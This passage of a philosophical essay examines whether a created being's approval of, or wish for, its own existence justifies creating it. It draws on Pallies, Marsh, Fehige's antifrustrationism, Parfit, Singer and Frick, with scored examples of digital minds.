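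But preferences can change without anyone becoming more expert. The mother's preference comes from her attachment to the child she has. Harman, whom Pallies quotes in *Pessimism and Procreation*, holds that an attachment can make a preference reasonable "although it would otherwise be unreasonable". The girl has no child to be attached to, so the mother's reason for being glad is not yet a reason for the girl to conceive.

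The writer's gladness is different. Howard (2015) points out in *Transforming Others* that something like a deadline justifies finishing the paper, and that it already exists when she is deciding. Thinking about tomorrow's gladness only helps her notice the deadline.

The girl would also be glad if she waited until she was twenty-four, because she would love the different child she had then. The same reasoning therefore supports both conceiving now and waiting. Harman notes that this proves the reasoning contains a mistake but doesn't show where. Attachment explains the mistake. The girl would love her child whichever choice she made, so her love is not evidence that she chose well.

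Howard extends the problem to decisions we make for other people, where we predict that they will be glad. She repeats a supposedly true story about one of the last of the Fratellini family of clowns. As an old man, he said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. Even if the father had confidently predicted his son's approval, he would have been wrong to do it. Howard thinks such a father goes wrong by considering only the future in which he breaks the legs. Had he left them alone, his son would presumably have been glad of that too. She concludes that predicted attitudes can help justify a decision, but only if we consider the attitudes in all the relevant possible futures.

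The clown exists in both of his possible futures, so we can compare his attitudes in each, but a couple deciding whether to have a child can consult the child's attitude only in the future where the child exists. Howard's test was not designed to settle whether the child's approval then gives the couple a reason to have the child. A follower of Hare will say that it does, because nothing opposes it. Others will say that it cannot favour either choice, because there is no comparison to make.

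### When both possible people would be glad

The girl's choice is easier in one respect, since she will have a child either way. She could have one child, Nia, now, or a different child, Tom, in ten years. Either would be glad to have been born. If their approval were all that mattered, she would have no reason to wait for the children's sake, even though Tom would have a better start. To explain why she should wait, we have to compare how well the two children would fare, which concerns their interests rather than their approval.

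We also can't always use a person's approval of their creation to rank two lives they might have. *It's Good To Create Happy People* compares a button that creates Bob with a welfare of 100 and one that creates him with a welfare of 10. Pressing the first is clearly better, but Bob might be glad to exist either way. Similarly, the lawyer's copy might approve of her creation whether she began life owing 500 or 250, so her approval would not excuse a lender who insisted on the larger sum without needing it.

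Approval comes in degrees, so perhaps Bob would be gladder at 100. But strength of approval is a poor guide to how good a life is, because people can be as strongly attached to a hard life as to an easy one. Hanson expects selection among copies to favour minds with that kind of attachment. If we ranked possible minds by how strongly they would approve of being created, we might prefer the minds most attached to life to the ones with the best lives.

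A defender of the claim may reply that creating a glad Bob is neutral whatever his level of welfare, so there is nothing to rank. *It's Good To Create Happy People* shows that this leads to a contradiction. Suppose that Joe already exists, and that someone can do one of the following:

1. create Bob at 100;
2. raise Joe's welfare by half a unit;
3. create Bob at 10 and raise Joe's welfare by one unit.

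If creating Bob is neutral, raising Joe's welfare by half a unit is better than creating Bob with a welfare of 100, because it does some good. Creating Bob at 10 while raising Joe's welfare by a whole unit is better still, because it does Joe more good, so it should also be better than creating Bob at 100. But creating Bob at 100 seems clearly best of all, since Bob gets 90 more units than he would at 10 and Joe gets only one fewer.

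Someone can escape by saying that a world with Bob and a world without him are incomparable, so that neither is better and they are not equal either. This is compatible with saying that Bob is better off at 100 than at 10. It has its own strange results, however. Imagine these worlds:

| World | Bob | Jane | Janice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | does not exist |

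A is better than B because it has more total welfare, shared equally. If adding Janice to a world makes the result incomparable with the original, then A is not better than C. B can't be better than C either, because A is better than B and so would also be better than C. Yet B differs from C only in that Jane is better off and Janice exists, with a life worth living. On this view, Janice's existence prevents Jane's gain from making the world better, even though Janice may be very glad to exist.

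These puzzles are compatible with the claim that creating a glad mind is permissible when the alternative is to create nobody. They are a greater problem for a maker who could have created a happier mind, or the same mind on better terms, and who claims that the mind's approval fully justifies the choice.

### How well people judge their own lives

If a person's approval is supposed to show that her life is at least good enough, it matters how well she can judge. Benatar argued in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that people greatly overrate their lives. Marsh's *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility* (2014) sets out the psychology behind this argument and adds to it.

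Most people tell researchers that they are reasonably happy. Benatar replies that they would say so even if their lives were bad, partly because they adapt. Marsh cites research by Suh, Diener and Fujita (1996) in which almost no bad event affected most people for more than three months, although people expect disasters to make them miserable for years. He also reports that people left paraplegic by car accidents are often happy again after a year. People remember good events more often than bad ones. They also persuade themselves that what happened was for the best; the Beatles' original drummer, for example, is apparently glad that the band dropped him before it became famous.

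People also judge by comparison. Many think someone has done well to live to a hundred, because few others get that far, though a much longer life might be better still. Most people think they are happier than most other people. Evolution may have encouraged such optimism, since creatures who value their lives tend to leave more offspring. Benatar says people overlook the many hours they spend bored, too hot, too cold or in need of a toilet. Marsh, drawing on the philosopher Dan Haybron, cites a study of how people felt at random moments. The average participant had negative emotions more than a third of the time.

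Some of this evidence now looks weaker than Benatar needed it to be. The 1978 study of accident victims by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman included only 29 victims. Their present happiness averaged 2.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.82 for a comparison group, so they had not fully recovered. In a 2007 analysis of two large surveys that had followed people in Germany and Britain for years, Richard Lucas found that long-term disability brought a lasting fall in life satisfaction, with little adaptation. Oswald and Powdthavee, who also used British data, reported partial adaptation in 2008. Marsh mentions a claim that flourishing requires about three positive emotions for every negative one, but in 2013 Brown, Sokal and Friedman showed that the mathematics behind that ratio was unsound. Psychologists also dispute whether people learn more readily from good news about their future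 than from bad.

The newer findings on adaptation give us more reason to trust people who say they are glad to have been born. If disabled people continue to report lower satisfaction, their reports reflect their circumstances to some extent. But other biases remain, and a person who forgets the bad times and thinks herself luckier than her neighbours may still overrate her life.

How strongly Anna's gladness suggests that her life is good depends on how many people with bad lives are also glad to have been born. Suppose we think there is an even chance that her life is good for her, and that 95% of people with good lives are glad. Learning that Anna is glad raises the chance that her life is good to 83% if 20% of people with bad lives are glad, but only to 54% if 80% are. In the second case, regret would be stronger evidence than gladness, because learning that Anna wished she had never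 been born would lower the chance to 20%.

Even if everyone would be glad to have been born no matter how their life went, it would not follow that our lives are bad. Marsh describes an American who was held prisoner in Vietnam for eight years, three of them in solitary confinement, and was severely tortured. The man says he would not now erase the experience. He may have learned something that other people have not, or he may be deceived. Marsh compares such judgements to the belief that we are not in a computer simulation. We would believe this even if we were in one, but that is no evidence that we are in one.

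Marsh also criticises Benatar for describing life's evils at length but barely mentioning its goods. Benatar says that most desires go unfulfilled, because billions of people want to be younger, richer and better looking. Marsh shows that one can easily argue the opposite, since billions of people want to see their families, eat good meals, hear music and talk to friends, and mostly do. If adaptation dulls suffering, it also dulls pleasure, so we may underrate some of the good things in our lives.

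Marsh concludes that we should take seriously the possibility that in many cases, though not all, either we are badly placed to tell how well a life is going, or we can tell and it is much more mixed than people realise. McMahan holds that having a child is usually permissible because parents can reasonably expect the good in her life to outweigh the bad significantly. If Marsh is right, many parents may have no basis for that expectation. Marsh adds that retroactive consent, the only kind a person can give to her own creation, "is not automatically authentic".

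One reply comes from Velleman, who says in an earlier paper, quoted by Marsh, that the person living a life is usually the best judge of whether it is worth continuing, and that liking parts of it can help to make them good for her. Marsh agrees up to a point, but thinks a life can still go badly in ways the person living it does not see. Another reply is that a child's life need only be barely worth living. This standard is low enough to satisfy most parents, but Marsh objects that it would also permit creating Kavka's slave child. Harman suggests that life contains many higher pleasures and few or no higher pains. Marsh doubts that pleasures and pains differ in this way.

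Marsh puts more trust in relationships. People who lose someone rarely wish they had never known that person, and he does not think bias alone explains this. That seems a better reason for confidence than a high score in a happiness survey, because a grieving person has not forgotten the bad part. He admits that relationships are fragile and that the argument needs more work.

### Approving of a life that is bad for you

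Pallies accepts for the sake of argument that Benatar is right about our welfare and that it would have been better for us never to have existed. He argues that creating people would still often be permissible, because they will approve of having been created.

In Pallies's main example, you are watching a meteor shower alone and would like company. Your father is ill and asleep. If you wake him, his headache and nausea will get worse, and he will sleep through a sunrise you would otherwise have watched together, so he will be worse off overall. But you know him well and have excellent reason to think he will be glad you woke him, even knowing all this. Pallies thinks you may wake him, and that it would be a little paternalistic to insist that his welfare matters more than his own view of being woken.

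Your reason for waking the father is your wish for company. The harm to his health is a reason against waking him, and your justified belief that he will approve weakens that reason. Pallies calls such a belief a defeater, and does not need the father's approval to be a reason for waking him. Similarly, parents need some reason of their own for wanting a child. The child's expected approval only weakens the objection that life will be bad for her.

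Pallies contrasts this with Harman's view, on which future approval is some reason to believe that one should do the thing. Suppose that waking your father would harm his health, but he will be glad whether you wake him or let him sleep. On Harman's view, as Pallies reads it, the two approvals balance, so you shouldn't wake him because of the harm. On Pallies's view, your father's approval of being awake weakens the objection to waking him, while his approval of having slept gives you no reason to let him sleep, so you may wake him. The difference is larger for creation, because nobody approves of not having been created. If approval were a positive reason, no opposing approval would balance the created person's, and parents would have some reason to have any child who would be glad to have been born. If approval only defeats objections, they may have the child, but the child's approval gives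 them no reason to. This fits the intuition, part of the asymmetry, that nobody is required to create happy people.

Approval can excuse an act only if you were justified in expecting it, and it can't excuse every harm. Serious and lasting approval can excuse more harm than a whim can, but you still shouldn't wake your father if it would cause him a week of agony. His approval also doesn't excuse waking him if he gives it only because he doesn't know what being woken did to his health, or because he hates himself and welcomes his own suffering.

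Pallies thinks many parents can stay within these limits. In surveys of 1.3 million people in 51 countries, most were at least moderately satisfied with their lives. He also reports studies in which more than 15% of American adolescents, and about 4% of adults, had seriously considered suicide in the past year. He concludes that parents can be justified in expecting approval, but only if they prepare and are committed, much as a well-prepared hiker can be justified in expecting to finish a difficult walk. The approval, when it comes, is usually serious, since few things matter more to people than their own lives and the friendships and projects in them.

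Marsh's doubts about optimism damage Pallies's argument less than McMahan's, because Pallies relies on approval, not on a belief that life is good. Suppose your daughter competes in gymnastics. Bias may make you believe falsely that her routine was the best. It may also make you care more about her routine than about the others, which isn't a mistake. Pallies thinks most people's attachment to their own lives is like this caring.

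To show that a fully informed person can still feel such approval, he imagines that hospital staff nearly switched you with another baby. Your other life would have been better for you, with kinder friends and greater achievements, and nobody else would have been worse off. He predicts that most people do not wish the switch had happened, because they are attached to the family and friends they actually have. He argues that if it is reasonable to prefer your actual life to a better one, it can be reasonable to prefer it to never having existed, even if never existing would have been better for you.

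Pallies adds that this holds only for people who already have those attachments. If we were souls in heaven choosing between the two lives, it would be inappropriate to choose the worse one. This is a difficulty for him, because a maker deciding whether to create someone is in a position closer to that of the souls. Your father already exists, and what he cares about tonight is part of your evidence that he will be glad tomorrow. A child who does not exist yet has no such cares. If her life would be bad for her, it is unclear why her parents should defer to attachments that will exist only because they created her. Pallies can answer that we often respect attitudes that people do not hold yet, and that it would be disrespectful to tell her later that her love for her life should have counted for nothing. But if her parents never had her, nobody would need to tell her this.

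A child may turn out to wish she had never been born. On the version of his view that Pallies states first, the defeater is her parents' justified belief that she would approve. If they prepared well and had good evidence, they acted permissibly, even though her life is bad for her. He leaves open a stricter version on which the defeater is her actual approval, which she never gives.

Pallies's argument concerns objections based on how badly a life goes for the person living it. The slave boy's serious and lasting approval could weaken the objection that slavery makes his life go badly, and his parents had a reason of their own for conceiving him, since they wanted the yacht. But the argument does not weaken Velleman's objection to the parents' disregard for their child.

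## A pill that creates a wish and satisfies it

Parents who create a child also create her attachment to her life, and being alive then satisfies it. *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (Fehige 1998) describes a smaller case with the same structure. We paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red, and we give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her wish that tree were red. Before she took the pill, she didn't care what colour it was. Now she has a wish, and it is satisfied. Have we done her any good?

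Most people say no, as long as we leave out other benefits the pill might bring. If Kate spent a happy afternoon looking at the tree, the pleasure might be good for her. So suppose that she never sees it, that the wish gives her no pleasure, and that she had never wanted more wishes. Then we have given her only a wish and its satisfaction, and she seems to have no reason to thank us.

Fehige assumes that the goodness of a world depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied. He argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is only as good as no preference, a view he calls antifrustrationism. A frustrated preference is still bad, so giving Kate the pill and leaving the tree green would have made her worse off, but giving her the pill and satisfying the wish it creates does not make her better off.

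Creating a mind is like giving Kate the pill when the tree is already red. Nobody has the mind's wishes before its maker switches it on. Afterwards it wishes to exist, and it does. If satisfying Kate's wish did her no good, the mind's wish to exist doesn't seem to make creating it good either. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes Fehige: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." He thinks we are obliged to satisfy those who have preferences, but not to create satisfied beings, which is close to Narveson's slogan about making people happy.

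A defender of the claim may reply that we dislike the story because we interfered with Kate's mind without asking her, whereas creating a mind interferes with nobody. But suppose a harmless, accidental knock on the head gave Kate the wish, and vandals happened to paint the tree the night before. Nobody gave her the wish on purpose, and she still doesn't seem any luckier than she was.

The defender may also say that existing matters to the new mind far more than a tree matters to Kate. That is probably true, but a stronger pill could make the tree matter to Kate more than her friends do. This would not make the pill a great benefit to her, and most of us would worry about her if she took it.

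### Parfit's painless addiction

Fourteen years earlier, in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit used a similar case against theories that measure how well a life goes by adding up its satisfied desires. In his example, he tells you that he is about to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but the desire will become very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit promises you as much of the drug as you will ever need.

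If each morning's desire has a weight of 10, forty years of addiction add 146,000 to your total. Almost everyone would still refuse the drug. Fear of running out doesn't explain this, because the supply is guaranteed in the story.

Parfit distinguished adding up particular desires from preferring one whole life, or one large part of a life, to another. You would prefer your life without the addiction, so on a theory based on preferences between whole lives, the addiction makes your life worse. He also imagined choosing between fifty superb years and an endless life that is barely worth living. The endless life would eventually contain more satisfied desire in total, but someone might reasonably prefer the fifty years. Parfit did not conclude that satisfied desires are worthless.

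This seems a better theory for people who already exist, but it is harder to apply to creation. You can compare your two possible lives before Parfit injects you. A mind that does not exist yet cannot compare anything, and once it exists, its maker may have given it the preference for its own life. Suppose the drug also made you prefer, on reflection, to live as an addict. You would oppose the injection beforehand and approve of it afterwards. Most of us would trust your earlier view, but a newly created mind has no earlier view.

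The online essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a pill, imagined by the philosopher Richard Arneson, that replaces desires instead of adding them. It removes a person's present desires and makes him want things that are easy to get, such as casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. Even if losing his old aims is bad for him, we can suppose that he gains more satisfaction than he loses. John Rawls objected in 1982 to the idea that the person should therefore take the pill. He called people who would give up any attachment for a higher total of satisfaction "bare persons", with no commitments that were really their own.

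Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* points out that we can satisfy a preference by changing the facts or by changing the preference itself, and argues that changing the preference sometimes seems morally right. A doctor who cures a smoker's craving does him more good than a friend who keeps buying him cigarettes. But the smoker presumably wants to lose the craving, whereas Kate never wanted to care about the tree.

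### One mind scored by two rules

We can see how much the choice of rule matters by scoring a single mind. It wants to exist (weight 10) and to do its work (weight 5), and it gets both. It also wants to be free of debt (weight 4), but it still owes money for its hardware.

Adding its satisfied wishes and subtracting its frustrated one gives a score of 10 + 5 − 4 = +11, which suggests that creating it was good. Under antifrustrationism, only the frustrated wish counts, so the score is −4, and creating it was bad unless something else made up for the frustrated wish.

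Suppose the maker raises the weight of the wish to exist from 10 to 1,000 and changes nothing else. The mind does the same work, owes the same money, and feels no happier. Its first score rises to 1,001, but its score under antifrustrationism is still −4.

These figures assume that the mind can keep existing for as long as it wants. If somebody deletes it while it still wants to continue, its strongest wish is frustrated.

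| Rule | Wish to exist at 10 | Wish to exist at 1,000 | Wish at 1,000, then deleted against its will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied minus frustrated | +11 | +1,001 | −999 |
| Antifrustrationism | −4 | −4 | −1,004 |

So a maker who gives a mind an intense love of life takes a large risk under either rule. On the additive rule, the gain if the mind survives is about as large as the loss if it doesn't. On antifrustrationism, strengthening the wish can make the outcome worse but never better.

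The mind has three wishes, and its wish to exist is the most like Kate's. To satisfy the mind's wish for work, the maker has to find it some, but switching the mind on creates and satisfies its wish to exist at the same time. Creating a wish by the same act that satisfies it is the easiest way to improve the score under the additive rule, but the score is weak evidence of whether the mind's life is good.

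### Singer's ledger

The philosopher Peter Singer came to a view much like Fehige's by thinking about killing. He was then a preference utilitarian, who held that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible, and he thought killing someone who wants to live is wrong mainly because it frustrates that wish. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why new preferences could not make up for the loss. If someone kills a man who wants to live and creates another who wants to live just as much, the total satisfaction of preferences is the same as before.

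In *Taking Life*, a chapter of *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) answers that satisfying an existing preference is different from creating a preference in order to satisfy it. People sometimes take a walk before a good dinner to work up an appetite, because they will enjoy the meal more, but nobody makes herself thirsty just because there is plenty of water in the house. Singer concludes that a new desire is worth creating only if the whole experience serves some longer-standing preference.

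He compares a new unsatisfied preference to a debit in a moral ledger. Satisfying the preference cancels the debit but adds no credit. The blog post *empty universe* (2011) gives another example, in which someone tricks you into craving marshmallows. On the ledger model, that person harms you but can cancel the harm by feeding you marshmallows. The mind in debt starts with debits of 10 + 5 + 4 = 19. Existing and working cancel 15, leaving 4. The result is the same as Fehige's, although the ledger also records a debit for as long as a wish remains unsatisfied.

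The model explains the procreation asymmetry. A child who will be miserable will have many wishes that nobody can satisfy, so by having her, her parents create debits they cannot cancel. A child who gets everything she wants leaves a balance of zero, which is no reason for or against having her. The model also explains why a woman should wait a few months to conceive if she would then have a healthier child. The less healthy child would probably leave a larger uncancelled debit.

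But no child gets everything she wants, so even the happiest life leaves a small debit. Singer saw that on this model it would have been better if none of us had been born. To test whether he could accept this, he compared two imaginary universes. In the Peopled Universe, several billion people enjoy love, friendship and meaningful work, and write literature and music as good as Shakespeare's and Mozart's, but they are mortal and some of their desires go unsatisfied. In the Nonsentient Universe, nothing ever feels or wants anything. On the ledger model, the Nonsentient Universe is better, but it seemed obvious to Singer that the Peopled Universe was.

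He therefore added a second kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences. This might be pleasure alone, or it might include love, friendship, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty. He admitted that his theory now had two kinds of value and no clear way to weigh one against the other.

McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, turns this admission into a dilemma. If happiness can outweigh frustrated preferences, ordinary parents may have children, but enough happiness in new lives could also outweigh a person's wish to go on living. Singer would then not have answered Hart. If preferences always take priority over happiness, nobody may kill a person to make room for happier ones, but no amount of happiness can justify having a child who will have even a few frustrated wishes.

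Singer later became a hedonistic utilitarian, for whom pleasure is good whether or not anyone wanted it beforehand. On this view a happy life has positive value, so the Peopled Universe is better than the empty one and the ledger's problem disappears. But this does not answer Hart's objection, since a hedonist can also add up the pleasures of a killed person's replacements. McMahan reports that Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek discussed the problem only briefly in 2014 and did not settle it. He thinks Singer's move to hedonism makes no difference to whether people are replaceable. People are replaceable under any theory on which the good that new people would enjoy is a reason to create them, whether that good is pleasure or satisfied preference.

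### Wishes that give us reasons to live

McMahan also objects to the ledger itself. He accepts it for what Bernard Williams called conditional desires, which matter only if the person who has them is going to stay alive, as is usually true of wanting water. But we also have categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or raise a child, which give us reasons to go on living. Babies have none. McMahan argues that if gaining and satisfying categorical desires never made our lives better, then on a preference view we would only acquire needs and get rid of some of them, so nobody could have positive well-being and no life could be worth living.

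Everyday experience supports him. A child who has no interest in music takes up the piano, comes to love it, and plays for sixty years. Few people would say that her teacher had merely created a need and given her a way to relieve it.

Still, the example is persuasive partly because she enjoys playing. If we remove the enjoyment, the friendships she makes through music, and her growing skill, she has only a strong daily wish to press certain keys, which she satisfies, and she looks much like Parfit's addict. The case therefore suggests that wanting things helps make our lives good, but not that satisfying a want is good when it brings nothing else. McMahan has a better argument against the view that preferences are *all* that matters than against Fehige's judgement about Kate.

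Fehige could also accept the conclusion that there is no positive well-being of this kind. He says that people who call themselves maximisers of preference satisfaction should call themselves minimisers of frustration. On that view, the best possible life, as far as preferences go, is one with no frustrated preferences.

### Promises and people

Frick (2014) argues in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* that both sides of this dispute misunderstand why it is good to benefit people. Utilitarians treat well-being as something to promote, so that there is as much of it as possible. If we should promote a value, a reason to give more of it to those who exist is also a reason to create new people who will have it. Frick calls this inference the Transfer Thesis and argues that it fails for many values. We have strong reasons to treat each other justly, but none to create more people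 so that they can do so too. Otherwise the demands of justice would be endless, because we could always serve it better by adding people.

Promises are a closer parallel. You have a reason to keep the promises you make, and a reason not to make one that you will break. But you have no reason to promise a stranger that you'll wave at noon tomorrow just because you could easily keep the promise. Your reason to wave depends on having promised someone that you would.

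Frick holds that our reasons to benefit a person similarly depend on that person's existence. He does not commit to a theory of well-being, so anyone who holds the preference view can adopt his idea and say that we have reason to satisfy a being's wishes if it exists, but no reason to create it in order to satisfy them. He thinks it matters that people have good lives because *people* matter. On his view, the utilitarian gets this backwards by treating people as containers for well-being.

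Both halves of the procreation asymmetry follow if the reason has a conditional form:

1. We have a reason to make this true: if we create someone, her life is worth living.
2. We can comply by creating nobody, or by creating someone whose life is worth living. The reason does not favour either.
3. If we know that anyone we created would have a miserable life, we can comply only by creating nobody. So we have a reason not to create her.

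This means the 15 units of satisfied preference are no reason to create the mind in debt. But once it exists, its wish to be free of debt gives us a reason to help, as anyone else's would. If its life is worth living despite the debt, the frustrated wish doesn't rule out creating it. Frick can therefore reject Singer's conclusion that it would have been better if nobody had been born.

Frick (2020), in *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry*, offers the same theory as a solution to the non-identity problem, and it has attracted a good deal of criticism. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find it more plausible than previous accounts but question how much it explains. An online post, *against conditional beneficence*, argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons that concern states of affairs with reasons that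 concern people. His argument does seem to need another step here, because a person could care about her children for their own sake, agree that well-being matters because people matter, and still think it would be good if there were one more person to care about.

The comparison with promises also has a difficulty. Keeping a promise isn't a gain, even for someone who has already made it, because she has only avoided breaking it. If well-being worked the same way, a wonderful life would only be one in which nothing had gone wrong, and Frick would end up with Fehige's view. So Frick has to apply the comparison to the reasons for creating people but not to the value of their lives once they exist. That position is coherent, but the comparison with promises isn't enough to support it.

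Frick's theory also allows us to judge Kate's case differently from the case of a new mind. Kate already exists, so we have reason to benefit her, and nothing in Frick's view rules out doing so by giving her a new wish. McMahan describes a theory on which satisfying a preference is a positive good for those who exist anyway, but is no reason to create somebody who will have that preference. Someone who accepts that theory could think the pill did Kate some good and still deny that a mind's satisfied wish to exist is any reason to create it.

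### Minds that want fourteen stars

Human wishes are hard to satisfy, because we want houses, company and success. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers minds whose wishes would be very easy to satisfy. A designer could build one that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, or wants somebody to press a particular red button at least once. If we count something as a preference whenever it helps explain how a system pursues its goals, such a mind could have preferences even without conscious experience.

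The additive rule makes it too easy to do good by creating preferences and satisfying them. Suppose a factory builds a million minds that each want the same button pressed, with a weight of 10. Pressing it adds ten million units of satisfied preference. If the factory had instead spent the money on curing people whose illnesses frustrate their plans, it would have needed a great many cures to do as much good by this rule. Under antifrustrationism, the million minds score zero, which seems closer to the truth.

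Some preference theorists would exclude such wishes. They might leave out unreasonable ones, such as the well-known example of a man's obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. They might also require the mind to endorse its wish, or to have feelings about it, so that it smiles when things go well and becomes tense when they don't. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that these requirements would exclude many designs. People want love, knowledge, achievement and pleasure, and a virtual world could probably supply something very like them at little expense, along with the feelings and endorsement.

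The designer could also make the wishes very strong, but it is hard to say what this means. In standard decision theory, the numbers that represent a mind's preferences describe how it chooses between risks, and multiplying them all by 100 changes none of its choices. A mind with weights of 10, 5 and 4 therefore behaves exactly like one with weights of 1,000, 500 and 400. Yet on the additive rule, the first scores 11 and the second 1,100.

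If we raise the wish to exist to 1,000 and leave the others at 5 and 4, the mind will accept much less risk of deletion to clear its debt. But this shows only that it cares more about existing than about its other aims. To compare its wishes with another mind's, we need a common scale, and Shulman and Bostrom find problems with the obvious candidates. If every mind gets equal weight, a digital thermostat may count for as much as a person. Weighting minds by bargaining power comes close to accepting that might makes right.

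If a maker justifies creating a mind by pointing to its overwhelming wish to exist, he has to explain what that wish outweighs. Usually the only answer is the mind's other wishes, which he may also have chosen.

### Informed and endorsed preferences

Many philosophers who like the preference view have tried to repair it by counting only some preferences. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, the collection that contains Fehige's paper, say they share the unfashionable belief that morality is essentially about welfare and welfare about preferences. One contributor, Richard Brandt, proposes that a preference is open to rational criticism if it would change when the person vividly imagined the relevant facts. Such a preference may depend on a false belief, a passing mood, a teacher's suggestion, or her overlooking some unpleasant fact about its object.

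Kate's wish may fail this test. If she learns that her interest in the tree came from a pill, and pictures clearly what a red tree would do for her, she may stop caring about it. But the pill could have given her a wish that no fact would change, and the wish would then pass the test *because* the pill was so effective.

Brandt treats bodily needs such as thirst separately, because chemical imbalances in the body determine them. A mind's wish to exist could be similar. If the mind's maker built the wish into the system that drives everything else the mind does, learning about its own prospects might have no more effect on the wish than reading about dehydration has on thirst. Such a preference would be fully informed in the sense that the mind knew all the facts, but the facts would have played no part in forming it.

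Counting only endorsed preferences has much the same weakness, because we could give Kate a second pill that makes her glad to care about the tree. If someone gradually comes to endorse a wish after doubting it and trying to live without it, the endorsement gives us some reason to take the wish seriously. But it adds little if a maker installed it together with the wish. Whether a maker may choose what another being wants is a separate question, and it is most pressing for minds built to serve.

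These tests still exclude some bad reasons for creating a mind. If the mind would stop wanting to exist after hearing an honest description of its life, its maker can't appeal to its preference. But passing the tests doesn't show that the life is good, because they measure how the mind relates to its wishes, not what its life is like.

### A miserable mind and a happy one

The alternatives to the preference view are easier to compare if we imagine two minds. Ruth strongly wants to exist (weight 10), but she is frightened and in pain for most of the day. She also wants the misery to end (weight 6), and it never does. Leo enjoys nearly every hour. He has a few small wishes (weight 3 altogether), all satisfied. He does not mind whether he exists, and would not be upset to learn that he would stop running tonight.

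| View | Creating Ruth | Creating Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied minus frustrated | Good (+4) | Good (+3) |
| Antifrustrationism | Bad (−6) | Neutral (0) |
| Preference between whole lives | Good | Neutral |
| Informed preferences | +4 if her wish to exist survives the facts, otherwise −6 | +3 if his small wishes survive, and more if the facts made him want to exist |
| Endorsed preferences | +4 if she endorses her wish to exist, otherwise −6 | +3 if he endorses his small wishes |
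| Happiness | Bad | Good |
| Objective interests | Probably bad, unless friendship or achievement makes up for the misery | Good if he has enough besides pleasure |

The additive rule slightly favours Ruth, and the claim that creation is unproblematic favours her more clearly. She prefers to exist, and we can suppose she pays her way. Leo may pay his way too, but he doesn't prefer to exist, so the claim doesn't cover him. Yet if people knew how both lives would go and had to choose between them, hardly anyone would create Ruth.

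Many animals are probably something like Leo, strange as he may seem. Singer imagines a Happy Sheep Universe, where lambs play in the fields, grow up, reproduce, and die quickly without suffering. He supposes that some conscious animals have no idea of themselves as existing over time, and so cannot want to go on living. If sheep are like this, none of them prefers to exist in the sense the claim requires. Singer still thought their universe obviously better than one without feeling. Anyone who agrees with him must accept that a life can be worth creating even if the one who lives it has no wish to exist.

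Judging this pair by happiness gives the most natural verdict, but it also has difficulties. A designer could make Leo blissful by having him stare at a wall, and many people would think he was missing something. On an objective list theory of well-being, he lacks important goods because he has no friends, knows very little, and has never achieved anything.

The usual objection is that nothing can be good for a person who is unable to care about it. David Velleman defends a version of this principle in Fehige and Wessels's volume, deriving it from "ought" implies "can". If the principle is right and Leo's maker built him unable to care about friendship, then friends would not be good for him, and he loses nothing by being alone. The maker has reduced what is good for Leo by reducing what he can care about. If the principle is wrong, Leo may lack something important that he will never miss.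 People who think a contented slave still has a bad life have probably rejected the principle, at least for freedom.

It seems reasonable to use different standards before and after a mind exists, because a preference can be a strong reason not to end a life without having been a good reason to start it. Before Ruth exists, her maker should ask what her life will be like. Her future wish to exist gives him little help, since she will have it however much she suffers. This matters even more if competition favours minds that value life over happiness. Once she exists, nobody should delete her against her will on the ground that her life is bad, just as nobody may kill an unhappy man who wants to live.

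### Why almost any life counts as a loss

Antifrustrationism also rejects Ruth, but it has implications that are hard to accept. Suppose a woman lives happily to ninety and gets everything she ever wants except to see the northern lights. If that wish had a weight of 1, her life scores −1, and as far as preferences are concerned, it would have been better if she had never lived. Her score would be the same if she had died at five with one unsatisfied wish of the same weight and almost no other wishes, so the extra eighty-five years of love and work make no difference to it.

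On this view, a maker can avoid creating a loss only if his minds get everything they want. He could harmlessly build minds that want fourteen stars, but he could hardly create an ordinary person without creating a loss. The claim that it is unproblematic to create minds that prefer to exist and can pay for their existence would then be false for nearly all such minds.

Defenders answer that antifrustrationism compares lives only when other things are equal, which is seldom the case. Existing people want children and want humanity to continue. If a couple's longing for a child has a weight of 30, and their daughter's frustrated wishes would add up to 20, having her leaves less frustration in the world than remaining childless. The view also doesn't recommend killing anyone, since death would frustrate the plans of the living.

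This is a fair answer for most families, but it makes the case for creating the daughter depend on how strongly other people want her. Kavka's slaveholder may want a slave very much, and the couple may long for their yacht. If we count these wishes, they could outweigh the frustrations of a slave who has learned to want very little.

Defenders also say that we misjudge the empty world because, when we picture the woman's life not happening, we imagine taking it away from someone who wants it. In the empty world, nobody wants anything. Singer suggests a similar reply for preference utilitarians. They could accept that a universe without feeling is as good as the Peopled Universe, and explain our reluctance to agree as the result of an evolved instinct to reproduce and look after our children. He did not accept this reply himself, though he admitted that such basic values are hard to argue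 about.

A debunking story of this kind can explain why we would value the woman's life even if it had no value, but it doesn't show that her life has no value. Evolution presumably also gave us our horror of pain, and antifrustrationists don't think that makes pain harmless. Their better defence is that the rival views have problems too, since anyone who adds up satisfied wishes has to welcome the million minds and their red button. Center on Long-Term Risk lists eight critical discussions of antifrustrationism and one favourable treatment, and leaves to new research the question of how a proponent could answer the critics.

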